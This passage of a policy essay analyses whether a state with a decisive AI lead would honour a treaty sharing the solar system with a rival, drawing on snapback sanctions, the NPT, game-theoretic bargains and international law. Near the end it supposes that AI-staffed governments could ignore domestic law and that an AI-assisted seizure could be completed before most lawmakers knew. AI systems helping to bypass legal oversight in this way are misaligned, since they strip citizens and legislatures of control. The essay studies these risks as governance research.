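The United Nations has tried a modest version of automatic punishment. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could file a complaint, and sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections. It meant that not everyone had to agree on punishment at the time of the violation. But states still had to apply the sanctions, and Iran was much weaker than the states that wanted to punish it, whereas a dominant A would be stronger than anyone who tried.

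Joint ownership might prevent the problem from arising, because if A had no leading AI of its own, it would have no lead to abuse. Forethought mentions a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for the major powers to develop the most advanced AI together. A could still try to seize the joint project, so how well this worked would depend heavily on where the chips were and who guarded them.

### Smaller and shorter deals

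A has less to gain by breaking a less generous treaty. Suppose the countries agree that whoever wins will leave the loser a fixed share of the 10,000 units. The table uses Forethought's assumptions, with even odds of winning, and again assumes that a failed breach leaves the winner with 1 unit.

| Share left to the loser | Value of the deal to each country beforehand | Chance of success the winner needs before a breach pays |
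|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | No breach needed |
| 1% | 3.00 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 3.48 | 98.9% |
| 50% | 3.70 | 92.5% |

Leaving the loser a tenth provides almost 90 percent of the benefit of an equal split, because most of that benefit comes from avoiding ruin. It also cuts the risk needed to deter a breach from 7.5 percent to about 1 percent. If enforcement is likely to be weak, B may be better off asking for a tenth that A will let it keep than asking for half.

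Another way to make a treaty more modest is to give it an end date. It might cover only resources that will be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. An end date also limits the damage if a government signs something foolish because it does not yet understand what it is giving away.

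But if A is dominant when the treaty expires, A will dictate the next one, and B will lose the insurance it wanted. Forethought adds that both countries might race for the stronger position at renewal, which could wreck the original deal. A clause letting either side cancel an unwise treaty would have the same weakness as the missile treaty's withdrawal clause.

### Technology in return for restraint

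A leader could also share technology with its rival in exchange for a promise to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. In each period, a country can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both countries. The first to make enough discoveries reaches transformative AI and gains a lasting benefit, while the other suffers a lasting loss. Neither knows in advance how many discoveries are needed.

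Under the bargain, B stops its research. Whenever A makes a discovery, it gives B an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, they race from then on.

Paying B in money would be simpler than sharing technology, but the deal could fail. A's lead would grow while it paid, until B was too far behind to race and A could safely stop paying. B would expect this and start racing just before that point, so by backward induction the deal would fail from the start. Sharing technology avoids this because B stays close enough to resume the race.

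The bargain may require a moderate gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only if A is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, B would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, A feels safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because A will then share more to remove a small risk of losing. Some of these bargains survive even if A can't tell whether B is doing research in secret, for example when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are very damaging.

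But the model ends when A reaches transformative AI. By then B has given up the contest, and nothing in the bargain restrains A afterwards. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe the same worry about promises to share the benefits of AI, which a leader could withdraw once its lead had grown large. To protect B's asteroids, A would have to share technology that B could use to defend them, which is presumably the technology A least wants to share.

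Stafford and Trager base their proposal on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and several could have built a bomb within a decade. The final treaty promised them the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could make them.

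Scholars disagree about how much the bargain contributed. The historian Swango argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it was not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help become more likely to seek weapons. One of these studies also finds that members of the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme, but that may be because countries that never wanted the bomb were more willing to join.

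The nuclear powers also promised in the treaty to pursue their own disarmament, though it set no deadline. They have exported reactors, which earned them money and influence, but none of the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises has given up its weapons.

### Would law or reputation restrain A?

That record would not surprise the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they argue that states comply with international law when it suits their interests, and that the law itself gives them little reason to comply. Andrew Guzman is more optimistic, arguing in *How International Law Works* (2008) that even selfish states have three reasons to comply: if they don't, other states may stop complying too, retaliate, or trust them less in future. A dominant leader need not worry much about the first two. Guzman had also argued in 2002 that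 international law matters least where the stakes are highest, as in war and arms control. On a treaty about the solar system, his view would therefore be close to Goldsmith and Posner's.

Reputation can still matter if A wants something from countries other than B, because suppliers could refuse to sell to a country that broke its word. To deter A, the boycott would have to make it lose at least as much as it gained from the breach. If A had seized B's half of the solar system, it would have to lose at least half of everything it now owned. If it had seized only a tenth, a much weaker boycott would be enough. The suppliers would also have to act together and remain hard to replace. Dutch chip-making machines are hard to replace today, but advanced AI might enable A to build its own just as its lead became decisive.

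A's own citizens might object if it broke an agreement. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment suggesting that public disapproval can make a government's reassurances credible, but they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when doing so benefited the country.

Domestic law does not depend on voters' mood in the same way, but American presidents have found ways around the limits on their power to attack. The law requires them to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised within 60 days. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as hostilities, and the Trump administration argued that its strikes on Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense. For some covert operations, a president may limit notice to eight leaders of Congress, so an AI-assisted seizure could be over before any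 other members knew about it.

American courts might not enforce the treaty either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international obligation but ruled that the courts could not enforce it, because Congress had not made it domestic law. A's legislature would therefore have to write the space treaty into law before A's lead became decisive. A later legislature could repeal that law, and a government whose soldiers and officials were AI systems might be able to ignore it.

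### Generosity and conviction

A might keep its word because it would lose so little by doing so. On Forethought's scale, A would lose about 0.05 by leaving B a tenth of the solar system, while B would lose 3 if A took it. If the scale means the same for both countries, A would willingly give up that tenth even if it cared only one sixty-fifth as much about B as about itself.

Present-day generosity is less encouraging. Rich countries gave about a third of one percent of their national income in development aid in 2024, less than half of the UN target. A government may also care less about how much it has than about staying stronger than its rivals. A tenth of the solar system would give B 1,000 units, a hundred times what either country started with, so A might fear what B could build with it. As one safeguard, Forethought suggests that early deals forbid harmful uses of the resources, such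 as making weapons. That might reassure A, provided it could inspect what B built.

Moral conviction has sometimes led a dominant country to accept much larger costs. Britain campaigned against the Atlantic slave trade for sixty years in the nineteenth century, when no other navy could rival its own. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain almost 2 percent of its national income a year. They found the campaign lasted largely because religious reformers held the balance of power in Parliament, so their convictions influenced politicians who needed their votes.

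Conviction can also be a reason to break agreements. In 1845 Britain passed a law allowing its navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, despite Brazil's protests that this violated its sovereignty. Few people today would say Britain was wrong. But if A's government believed that B mistreated its own people, it might feel morally obliged to break the space treaty.
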